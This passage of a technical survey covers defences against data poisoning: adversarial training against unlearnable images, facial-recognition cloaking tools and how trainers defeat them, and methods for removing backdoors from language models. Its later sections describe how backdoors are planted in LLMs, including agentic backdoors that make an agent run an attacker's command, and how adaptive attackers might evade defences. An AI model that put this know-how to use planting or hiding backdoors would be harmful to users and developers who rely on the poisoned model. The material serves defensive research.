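When the defender trained with ε = 16/255, half the attacker's budget, the poison lowered accuracy by less than a point. But accuracy was only 67.4%, 27 points below what ordinary training achieves on clean data. Most of that loss came from the large ε that the attack forced the defender to use. Matching the attacker's 32/255, as the theorem prescribes, would have reduced accuracy far more.

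ADVIN depends on the attacker controlling the whole dataset. With 80% of the images poisoned, adversarial training at 8/255 reached 80.6% accuracy. Training on only the clean 20% gave 74.0%, so the poisoned images helped. Leaving a small share of the images clean greatly weakens this attack, as it did in Fowl and colleagues' tests of ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues' targeted attack on adversarial training needed to poison only 4% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet, because it didn't try to lower overall accuracy. The attacker's budget was 16/255 and the defender's was 2/255, so the bound on clean loss didn't apply. Even with equal budgets, the bound wouldn't rule out such attacks, because it limits the average loss over all images, and one wrong answer in 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

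### Entangled features

All these attacks need a larger budget than the defender's to do serious harm. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 with equal budgets of 8/255 for attacker and defender. Their poisons, called EntF, "entangle" the features of different classes, making them overlap so that the images are less useful for telling the classes apart. Poisoning the whole training set lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by 13.3 points, about seven times as much as earlier attacks did. Wen and colleagues calculate that discarding 83% of the training data would do the same damage. Wang and colleagues' measurements support this estimate, since adversarial training on only a clean 20% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 11 points.

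With EntF, the worst-case loss on the poisoned images is still an upper bound on the clean loss, because each original image is within the simulated attacker's reach. But if the classes overlap, no network can make that worst-case loss low, so the clean loss can be high without violating the bound.

Defenders can get higher accuracy on EntF data by not using adversarial training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a network trained on this data scored 83.1% with ordinary training and 73.6% with adversarial training. Adding only strong random crops and colour changes to ordinary training raised accuracy to 90.8%. Wen and colleagues propose a hybrid attack meant to harm both kinds of training.

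### When the defender also wants protection at test time

Many people who use adversarial training also want the finished model to resist test-time attacks, so clean accuracy is a poor measure of damage for them. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe stability attacks, which poison the training data to remove this resistance. The attacker uses a surrogate model, adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255, to strengthen the features that already point to the correct class.

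In the model with 10,000 weak features, the attacker adds 0.02 to every feature in the direction of the example's label, so each weak feature averages 0.03 in class +1. During training, the simulated attacker subtracts 0.02, which returns the average to its clean value of 0.01. The defender therefore learns the ordinary classifier, which scores 92% on clean data. But at test time an attacker can lower its accuracy to about 49% by moving each weak feature by 0.02, compared with 84% for the classifier that uses only the strong feature. To make the weak features useless during training, the defender needs a budget of 0.03.

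On CIFAR-10, with all the images poisoned and the attacker and defender both limited to perturbations of 8/255, accuracy under a strong set of test-time attacks fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would think the training had gone unusually well. Poisoning only part of the dataset also lowered accuracy. In a test with a somewhat weaker test-time attack, accuracy was 50.6% after training on clean data, 49.2% with 40% of the images poisoned and 43.7% with 80% poisoned.

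Tao and colleagues extended the earlier argument by one step to prove that a defender's budget of twice the attacker's is always enough in principle. The poisoner moves the original image by up to ε, and a test-time attacker can also move the original by up to ε, so the attacked image is at most 2ε from the poisoned one. A simulated attacker with a budget of 2ε can therefore reach it. Like the bound on clean loss, this result doesn't guarantee a small loss.

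In practice, a training budget of 14/255 worked best against poisons of 8/255. It restored accuracy under attack to 48.6% and gave 80.0% on clean images. The best training budget thus depends on the defender's aim as well as the attacker's budget, ε. Against attacks on clean accuracy, it is often below ε. To keep protection against test-time perturbations of size ε, Tao and colleagues recommend a training budget of about 1.5 to 1.75 times ε.

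### Unlearnable data in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to make poisons that succeed whatever budget ε the defender chooses. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues' poisons and a later method called SEM are effective only if the defender's budget is less than half the attacker's. EntF is effective only against large budgets. A defender could therefore avoid either attack by choosing a suitable ε. The paper's own poisons, MI-UE, gave the lowest accuracy of the methods it compared on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training and under adversarial training at 2/255, 6/255 and 8/255. At 4/255 they were about as effective as SEM. If this holds up in other tests, defenders will no longer be able to avoid poisoning easily by changing ε.

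*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) aims to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. Like EntF, this makes the classes harder to separate instead of giving the network a misleading shortcut. Adversarial training on the poisoned images reached 74.5%, which the paper reports as 21.5% below training on the originals. That implies about 95% or 96% on the original images, which is typical of ordinary training, not adversarial training. Part of the drop is therefore probably the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses even without poisoning. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that loss was nine points.

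Poisons also now take less computation to make. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers, so the attacker doesn't have to train a deep network. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that many poisons work by giving each class a pattern simple enough for a linear model to learn. Adversarial training is good at breaking such patterns when its ε is large enough, but it is less effective against poisons that make the classes overlap, because there is no single pattern to break.

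## Training on simulated poisons in facial recognition

People who want to stay out of facial recognition systems can use free software to alter their photographs before posting them. They are technically the attackers, like the owners of unlearnable images, and the company that collects the photographs is the defender. Because the software is public, the company can run it on other photographs and train on the results, without guessing the method or the size of the changes.

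### Fawkes and LowKey

A facial recognition system usually has two parts. A feature extractor, a neural network trained on a very large number of faces, turns each face into a list of numbers. A database stores these lists for photographs of known people. To identify someone in a new photograph, the system finds the stored face with the most similar numbers. *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a survey of 30 protection tools, classifies Fawkes and LowKey as attacks on the database, not on the training of the extractor. So in the simplest systems, the poison changes only the stored numbers.

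Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a tool that adds a faint "cloak" to each photograph. For a photograph x of a user, say Alice, it searches for the change δ that does the following:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(xₜ)‖, while the visible change stays below ρ

Here f is a feature extractor and xₜ is a photograph of someone whose features are very different from Alice's. The search resembles feature collision, the attack from *Poison Frogs!*, but the cloaks have to hide Alice in every future photograph, not just one. The system learns the wrong features for her, so it matches a new, unaltered photograph of her to somebody else. This works only if the database contains someone whose features are closer to Alice's real features than those of her cloaked photographs are. The cloaks succeeded 68% of the time with two people in the system and over 99% of the time with more than six.

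Fawkes limits how much it changes an image by capping DSSIM, a measure of how different two images look to a person, rather than by setting an ε budget in pixel values. Shan and colleagues set the cap, ρ, at 0.007.

The cloaks have to work on an extractor that the user has never seen. Cloaks computed on an ordinary extractor failed completely against Face++, a commercial service. Shan and colleagues then adversarially trained their own extractor and used it to compute new cloaks. These protected every test photograph against Face++, Microsoft and Amazon. The test used 50 cloaked photographs of a single researcher.

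Fawkes did much worse in a larger test that Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) reported in *LowKey*. Their own tool alters a photograph to move its features as far as possible from the original's on four extractors at once, with and without blurring, while penalising visible changes. They protected 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and counted how often two commercial services still recognised them.

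| Service and measure | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The top-50 figure matters because police often work from a list of candidates.

### Training on the tool's output

In August 2020, the chief executive of Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web, suggested that his company could use Fawkes to improve its own model. The University of Chicago's computer science department published a reply from Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes' developers. Zhao compared the idea to adversarial training, which he said "does not work against a poisoning attack", because the company wouldn't know which photographs were cloaked.

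Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the idea and found that the company doesn't need to know. Their method has three steps:

1. The trainer takes photographs of people whose names it knows and runs the protection tool on them.
2. It trains the extractor to give the right name for both the original and the altered version of each photograph.
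3. It uses this extractor for everyone, including people whose photographs it has only in altered form.

The experiments used over 50,000 FaceScrub photographs. In each trial, one person was chosen as the protected user, all of that person's training photographs were altered, and the system was tested on unaltered ones. The results were averaged over 20 users. The simulated poisons came from 265 other people in the collection.

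Without this training, systems that used nearest-match search or retrained the whole network misidentified protected users 73% to 77% of the time. Systems that retrained only the last layer did so at least 93% of the time. After training on the tools' output, all three kinds of system had error rates below 8%. *FaceCure*, the code published with the paper, includes a worked example for one actor. The actor's protection rate fell from 97% to 3% with Fawkes and from 94% to 3% with LowKey.

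Retraining the whole network is the most informative case. In that case, the training set already included the unaltered photographs of everyone else, and the defender added only altered copies for the 265 people. The improvement therefore can't come from training on more faces.

This training didn't reduce accuracy for people who used no protection. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* (2023), a commentary on the paper, reports that their error rate was 8% before the training and that the rate for all users was 5% to 8% afterwards. A company might still hesitate to replace a more accurate extractor with a robust one when few people use protection. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr therefore built a system that tries the accurate extractor first and uses the robust one only if no stored face is a close match. This works because Fawkes and LowKey usually move a photograph's features away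 from all real faces. The combined system was at least as accurate on clean photographs as the accurate extractor alone, and experiments on a second collection, PubFig, gave similar results.

Users could respond by working together, each altering their photographs to match another user's face, so that the accurate extractor finds a close but wrong match. The company could then check whether the matching photograph shows signs of tampering.

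Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr trained one extractor on photographs altered by LowKey and two versions of Fawkes. It resisted all three, but this doesn't show whether training on one tool would protect against another. Their detectors, which only judge whether someone has altered a photograph, give some indication. A detector trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of LowKey photographs, but one trained on LowKey caught only 44% of Fawkes photographs. Detectors can also harm the tools' users, since the police could single out people who try to avoid recognition. Even Fawkes' mildest setting, which gave no protection, was detectable with 99.1% accuracy.

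These experiments had only one protected user at a time, and all the faces were already cropped and aligned, which may have made the company's task easier. But counting only the best match favoured the user.

### A posted photograph can't be changed

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr argue that better tools won't solve the problem, because users have to move first. They describe a game in which users post newly altered photographs each round and the company adds them to its collection. If the company finds a training method in round 10 that defeats the tools used up to round 6, it can train on photographs from those six rounds and ignore the rest. Faces change slowly enough that the old photographs remain useful for years.

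In slides from 2022, Carlini, who worked on a later version of the paper, expressed the difference as an order of quantifiers. A user who poisons a database needs

one alteration that works for all models

whereas a user who can alter the photograph being identified needs only

for each model, an alteration that works

The second task is easier because the user acts after the model is trained and can respond to it. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), for example, presents patterns that people paint on their faces before a camera sees them. The drawback is that they have to wear the paint.

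The company can also wait for a newer extractor, which the altered photographs may not fool. Photographs altered with Fawkes 0.3 caused a 55% error rate on the extractor that version targeted, but at most 5% on newer ones. Fawkes 1.0 targeted a newer extractor but failed against MagFace, which appeared in March 2021, eight months after Fawkes' first release. LowKey still worked against MagFace but did poorly against CLIP, which wasn't designed for recognising faces. CLIP misidentified 18% of unprotected people and less than 30% of LowKey users.

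Updating the tool didn't restore the protection users had lost. When half of a user's photographs had the old cloak and half had the new one, an extractor vulnerable to the new cloak misidentified the user only 6% of the time, because it could match new photographs to the ones with the old cloak.

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr also tested whether alterations lose their effect over time in ordinary object recognition, where researchers publish many new models each year. They altered ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 to fool a network from 2014. The alterations lowered another 2014 network's accuracy from 72% to 28%, but a 2020 network's only from 83% to 65%. Newer networks weren't always more resistant, since the most resistant one dated from 2018. The alterations were computed with a single gradient step on one network, so a stronger attack might have stayed effective for longer.

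Shan and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that Fawkes wasn't future-proof. When they made the company's extractor much more robust than the user's, protection fell to 64%. Raising the limit on visible changes above 0.01 restored it to 100%, but users can do this only for photographs they haven't posted yet.

Old, unaltered photographs also weaken protection. In one test by Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr, adding ten of them per user, about 10% of the total, reduced protection to below 20% for both tools. A company could also use only photographs posted before the first such tools existed. Zhao said in 2020 that people's cloaked photographs would eventually outnumber the old ones, but that doesn't help against a company that can tell the two apart.

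### Replies and later tools

The paper concluded that users should stop posting photographs or support laws against the misuse of facial recognition. ICLR Blogposts note that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion, and suggest technical tools as a stopgap because legislation is slow. Emily Wenger, another of Fawkes' developers, also argued for such tools, and UChicago CS quotes her as saying that companies will exploit loopholes in any regulation. A revised version of *Ulixes* (2020), which describes another cloaking tool, cites the failure of Fawkes and LowKey as a reason to develop protection that doesn't rely on poisoning.

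Developers have kept producing such tools. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) presents Chameleon, which computes one mask for all of a person's photographs and gave over 90% protection against extractors it hadn't used to make the mask. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such a mask from only one photograph and tests it on ten recognition models. *AuraMask* (2026) tries to make the alterations attractive, because users care how they look in photographs. But success against an extractor that wasn't used to make the mask is weaker evidence that a tool works than success against one trained on the tool's own output, and no test can include future extractors.

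*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) reverses the simulation by training the user's protection tool against a surrogate adversary that tries to restore the original face, so that the tool's alterations survive attempts to remove them. This is the closest user-side counterpart to poison immunity. The training prepares photographs for the removal methods the developers simulated, but the company can choose a different method once the photographs are online.

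Even routine image processing can weaken these tools. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) reports that alterations meant to spoil training lose much of their protective effect when images are resized, compressed as JPEGs or converted to grey, and it introduces new alterations designed to survive resizing. Shan and colleagues had found that compression harmed the recogniser more than it harmed the cloak, so the effect of processing seems to depend on the tool and the test.

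Companies can also remove the alterations before training. LightShed targets tools that stop image generators from copying artists' styles. Like Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr, it gets its training data by running a public protection tool on clean images. It trains a network on the pairs to estimate what the tool added, then subtracts that estimate from protected images. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image-editing models can remove protection better than some methods that had clean images to learn from. A defender may therefore not need a copy of the tool.

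### Simulating once or in every batch

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr prepared their simulated poisons once, before training, while poison immunity computes new ones for every batch. Preparing them in advance allows a full-strength attack. Fawkes' search took 1,000 steps per photograph in the original experiments, compared with five in a poison immunity batch. The tools needed about 30 seconds per photograph on a graphics card. At that rate, with about 94 photographs per person, preparing the simulated poisons would have taken roughly 15 days on one card. However, the trainer can reuse them indefinitely, and the training lasted only 500 steps.

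Fixed poisons are suitable here because the real ones are fixed too. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr point out that this makes the trainer's task much easier than ordinary adversarial training, which has to resist an attacker who can respond to the finished model. But a network might learn to recognise one tool's typical alterations and remain vulnerable to another's, as the LowKey detector did. Poison immunity recomputes its attack as the network changes, so the network can't rely on memorising a fixed set of alterations. However, it still simulates only the kinds of attack that the defender chose.

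A tool could make it less useful to simulate its alterations in advance by changing each user's photographs in a secret, randomly chosen way, so that training on one user's photographs doesn't help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr call the design of such a tool an open problem, and a company could still wait for a better feature extractor.

### When the poisoning is hidden

Most poisoners don't publish their tools, so a defender who has no sample of the attack has to guess what to simulate. A wrong guess can leave the model vulnerable. For example, training on noise patches gave little protection against a logo.

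The argument about who moves last applies only partly to hidden poisons and backdoors. Hidden poisons also can't change after the defender has collected them, and Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr extend their argument to backdoors because a trigger is useless if the poisoning failed. But someone protecting their privacy has to defeat every recogniser for years, while a backdoor attacker may need to defeat only one model, once. A face recognition company loses little more than time by waiting for a better model, whereas a developer who unknowingly deploys a backdoored model may suffer the damage before a better one arrives.

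A new model may not remove the problem. Fawkes and LowKey depend on weaknesses shared by the extractors they were computed on, and newer extractors may lack these. But a backdoor that uses a sticker and a false label needs no surrogate model, because any network that learns from the data can learn to associate the sticker with the label. Carlini and Terzis (2022), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a backdoor by altering 300 of 3 million captioned images, or 0.01%. Three images were enough to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. They attacked models trained the same way as CLIP, which had largely resisted LowKey.

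The two cases also differ in who can see whether the attack worked. Users of Fawkes can't inspect the company's system, while the company can test it on old photographs it trusts. With a hidden backdoor, the attacker can try the trigger on the deployed model, while the defender sees normal accuracy on clean data and has no reason to look for a better training method. If someone later discovers the attack, the defender can reproduce it and retrain on the stored data, as a face recognition company would, but this can't undo what the attacker already did with the previous model.

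## Simulated attacks in language model training

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection, much of it copied from the web, where an attacker can plant pages. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Because text has no pixels to adjust, defenders simulate such attacks by perturbing the model's internal numbers, having another language model propose triggers, or planting backdoors of their own and studying what these have in common.

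### About 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

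The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. This was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Manoj and Blum had proved a similar result for simpler models.

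This is a problem for defences designed around a poison fraction. A filter that discards the most suspicious 1% of the largest dataset would throw away 2.6 billion tokens to catch 420,000 poisoned ones. An attacker can also get past an imperfect filter with little extra effort. If the filter catches 90% of the poisons, publishing 2,500 documents still gets 250 into the training set. Testing a defence at a fixed poison fraction can also mislead. A fraction of 0.1% would put about 155,000 poisoned documents in the largest dataset, and a detector that looks for groups of similar examples might find those but miss 250.

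Guarantees that depend on the number of poisons, such as those from differential privacy, fit this threat better because adding clean data doesn't weaken them. The noise needed to protect against 250 poisons is still a problem.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

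Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer, survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used for initial training and then put the models through three stages of clean training. The 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When they reduced the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. That is about as much text as in the 250 documents, but a success rate above zero is a much weaker result than reliable control, so complex behaviour may take more poison to plant.

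### Why text has no pixel budget

A limit on pixel changes, such as 16/255, cannot be applied to tokens because they have no equivalent of a small change in pixel value. Raising a pixel value from 100 to 108 leaves a picture almost unchanged. A model's software also gives each token an identification number, but the next number may belong to an unrelated word. An attacker can replace, insert or delete tokens, and changing one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The gradient methods that compute image poisons also need inputs that, unlike tokens, vary smoothly.

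Limiting how many words the attacker can change, as one limits the pixels in a patch, covers only some triggers. A trigger can also be a writing style, a sentence structure, or a topic that users raise in many different words. In the test that gave 92.7%, the trigger was a folder name that could plausibly appear on a user's computer. A rare string of symbols succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. The attacker's goal also varies, because a language model can produce any text, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of labels that a defender can check one by one.

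### Perturbing hidden activations

Inside the model, text does become a smoothly varying quantity. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer turns these into new lists, the hidden activations. Latent adversarial training lets a simulated attacker change the activations directly. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g the part after it, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the problem as

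minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Latent adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. The hope is that a trigger, whatever its wording, works by shifting the activations in some direction. If ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, is large enough, the simulated attacker may find that direction without finding the trigger. The attacker can also produce activations that no real text would, so some of the training may be wasted.

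The choice of ε is harder to justify for activations than for images, where a person can judge whether a change of 16/255 is visible. Casper and colleagues tried a range of bounds and layers and chose the layer that gave the best results, the fourth of 32 in their largest model. They acknowledge having no principled way to choose the perturbation size.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 20,000 examples and planted eight backdoors with 25 poisoned examples each. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean examples while perturbing its activations, which is called a latent attack. They measured the model's loss on the backdoor responses and on ordinary text rather than an attack success rate. Latent attacks gave a better trade-off between the two losses than attacks on the embeddings on one dataset, but a worse one on another dataset with the same eight backdoors. Some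 settings strengthened the backdoors, and sometimes even random perturbations did.

The simulated attacker in these tests was untargeted, meaning that it only tried to make the model's normal answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific goal, much as poison immunity does. For a prompt x with a good answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, the attacker looks for

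δ = the change, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The defender then trains the model to give the good answer despite this change. This requires examples of the kind of harm a backdoor might cause, but not the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound on the length (ℓ2 norm) of the change, and again chose the bound by trial. A defender facing an unknown backdoor can measure how each bound affects the model's ordinary ability, but not how well it removes the backdoor.

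They tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each trigger was a short string that made the model comply with harmful requests. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, with and without latent attacks. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows results for two of the five backdoors when the defender knew nothing about the trigger.

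| Backdoor and test | Before | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with trigger | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| First, without trigger | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Second, with trigger | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Second, without trigger | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The latent attacks made a large difference, though the second trigger still lowered the safety score by almost four points. These scores can't be converted into attack success rates, so it is unclear how often the model still gave a harmful answer. The latent attacks reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

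A related method called BEEAR also perturbs the model's internal representations until it gives unwanted answers, then trains it to give safe ones under the same perturbations. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, note that the success of such methods varies between models and attacks. They also found that, in a 4-billion-parameter model, the activation direction associated with a backdoor overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Simply removing the backdoor direction made the model more likely to produce harmful answers, a side effect that accuracy tests can miss. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights to remove the backdoor while preserving four refusal directions, but the defender must already know the trigger.

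All these methods repair a model after it has been trained. Latent attacks could in principle be used while the model trains on the poisoned data, but neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested this.

### Triggers written by a language model

A defender can also search for triggers in actual text. Gradient methods can't do this directly, but a language model can read examples, suggest a pattern and revise it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use Llama-3.3-70B for this purpose. The model they defend is BERT-base, a much smaller one that they train to classify text. Their procedure has five steps:

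1. They train the classifier on the poisoned data and find the label the attacker seems to favour. Poisoned examples tend to show large swings in the classifier's confidence early in training.
2. They show Llama texts with this label and ask it to describe any pattern that might be a trigger.
3. Llama applies its suggested pattern to texts with other labels.
4. The classifier's loss shows how strongly the changes push it towards the attacker's label, and Llama uses this feedback to revise its instructions. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
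5. They add the best trigger to the entire training set, keep the labels the texts already have, and retrain the classifier on both versions.

In one example, the trigger was the meaningless word "cf", and Llama found it in three rounds. The approach resembles reconstructing a trigger patch from a suspect image classifier, except that Llama searches over patterns it can describe rather than pixels.

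Zhang and colleagues tested it on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The results for each kind of trigger, averaged over the three datasets, were as follows.

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
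| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

Across all twelve tests, attack success fell on average from 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. Accuracy fell much further, from 90.6% to 70.3%, in the test on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger. A grammatical pattern also occurs in ordinary text, and rewriting reviews to fit it may have changed their meaning while their labels stayed the same.

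ONION, a much simpler defence, deletes words that make a text less predictable. It did slightly better against rare-word triggers, holding attack success to 11.6% on average, but had almost no effect on sentence-structure triggers, which still succeeded 93.8% of the time. The language model is therefore most useful against triggers that can't be detected from any single word.

BadLLM-TG repairs a model after the poisoned training but needs the poisoned dataset. The sample given to Llama must also contain enough poisoned examples to reveal a pattern. This is easy when 20% of the data is poisoned, and the researchers tested fractions from 10% to 40%. But if only 250 documents in a dataset of 260 billion tokens were poisoned, a sample would almost certainly contain none of them. A model that writes free text also has no short list of labels that the defence could search for the attacker's target.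 Zhang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence and, for example, designs a trigger that is hard for Llama to describe.

### Learning what backdoors have in common

The defender can also simulate the whole attack, including the training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, describe a method called ProtoPurify that does this many times in advance. For each simulated attack, they train two copies of the same base model with the same settings, one on clean data and one with a backdoor. Subtracting the weights of the first from those of the second gives

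v = θ(backdoored copy) − θ(clean copy)

The subtraction removes most of what both copies learned about the task and leaves mainly the backdoor. Without the clean copy, the method also damaged normal skills, and accuracy on an emotion dataset fell to between 0% and 24%.

Chen and colleagues found that the vectors from different attacks point in similar directions, and they average them into "prototypes". To repair a suspect model, they pick the prototype most similar to its change from the base model. They split the change in each upper layer into independent components, find those that best match the prototype, and shrink them by 90% to 100%. They leave the lower layers, which handle more basic features of language, unchanged.

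They tested two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on five classification datasets with four attacks. When testing on one dataset, they excluded the prototypes built from it. Averaged over the 20 tests for each model, the results were:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 10.1% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
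| Mistral-7B | 93.8% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |

The paper's summary reports an attack success rate below 10% and an accuracy loss below 3%. The average accuracy loss was below 3%, though the largest was 9.6 points. Attack success was below 10% in only 16 of the 40 tests and reached 33.1% in one. Results on text generation were more consistent. Using prototypes from classification tasks alone, ProtoPurify reduced the success rates of three attacks from 59.5–100% to 6–9%.

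BEEAR did about as well in some of these tests. For an emotion classifier with a topic as its trigger, BEEAR reduced attack success from 98.8% to 12.8% and left accuracy at 88.3%, while ProtoPurify reduced attack success to 11.7% and left accuracy at 86.1%. ProtoPurify is faster because its simulated training happens only once for each base model, and each repair then takes five to ten minutes. It needs the original base model for comparison but not the poisoned data.

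The method acts only on finished models, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker changed the data or the weights. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training run, and one of their four attacks edits the weights directly. They also tested an attacker who knows the method and strengthens the backdoor's components in advance. Making them 1.2 times as strong barely helped, because if the defender shrinks a component by 95%, 6% of the original strength remains instead of 5%. Making them 1.5 times as strong cut the model's accuracy to 48.3%, which would make the tampering obvious. An attacker who trains a backdoor whose weight changes don't resemble the prototype is a greater concern, because the method would then shrink the wrong components.

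In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that backdoors share internal mechanisms. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then removed one at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. In another model, removing a backdoor that was planted later weakened two that the model's developers had planted during its original training.

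Bouger and colleagues suggest using this as a defense. A developer would plant harmless backdoors and remove them, hoping to also remove any that an attacker had planted. But backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of others. Every trigger in the experiments consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned only to ignore that kind of phrase. The defense might not work against backdoors triggered by a topic or a writing style.

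### Attackers who run the training

The data-only attacker from the first section must finish the poisons before training begins. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can instead download the finished model and train it further, for example to remove its refusals or restore dangerous knowledge. Wang and Luan class this threat, called harmful fine-tuning, with poisoning because in both cases malicious data corrupts a model. If the attacker can only upload examples to a company's fine-tuning service, the company still runs the training and can inspect or alter it, but a developer can't do this when attackers train published weights themselves.

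Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for this before its release. The simulated attacker has to carry out a training run of its own, and the defender looks for starting weights from which such runs fail. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack that starts from θ, the aim is to

minimise over θ: L(θ; ordinary data) − λ × the average over simulated attacks A of L(A(θ); harmful data)

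The first term preserves ordinary ability. The second, scaled by λ, favors parameters that still do badly on the harmful task after the attacker has trained them. The attacker's problem in *MetaPoison* also has one training process inside another, but here the defender has to predict the attacker's training instead of the reverse.

An ε budget and a poison fraction also no longer limit the attacker, because the attacker chooses all the data. The remaining limits are the number of examples the attacker has and the computing time available. The attacker moves last and can examine the weights, choose the learning rate and start again after a failure. In facial recognition, the company that trained last had this advantage over people who had already posted their photographs.

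A model with a single weight w shows why this is difficult. Suppose an attacker tries to move w from 0 to 1 by minimising the harmful loss (c/2)(1 − w)². Each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηc. If ηc is 0.1, 35% of the distance remains after ten steps. If a defender makes the loss flatter by reducing c tenfold, 90% remains. But if the attacker then raises the learning rate tenfold, the remaining distance is again 35%. A defence trained against one learning rate may therefore delay only attackers who use that rate, so the simulation has to cover many possible training runs.

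Sheshadri and colleagues tested unlearning against a very weak attacker who retrains the model. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking, then trained it up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. This restored 74.7% of the lost performance on average when the original unlearning hadn't included latent attacks, and still restored 59.9% when it had. The simulated attacker in those latent attacks changed only the model's activations, while retraining changes its weights, so some of the protection carried over to a kind of attack that the unlearning hadn't included.

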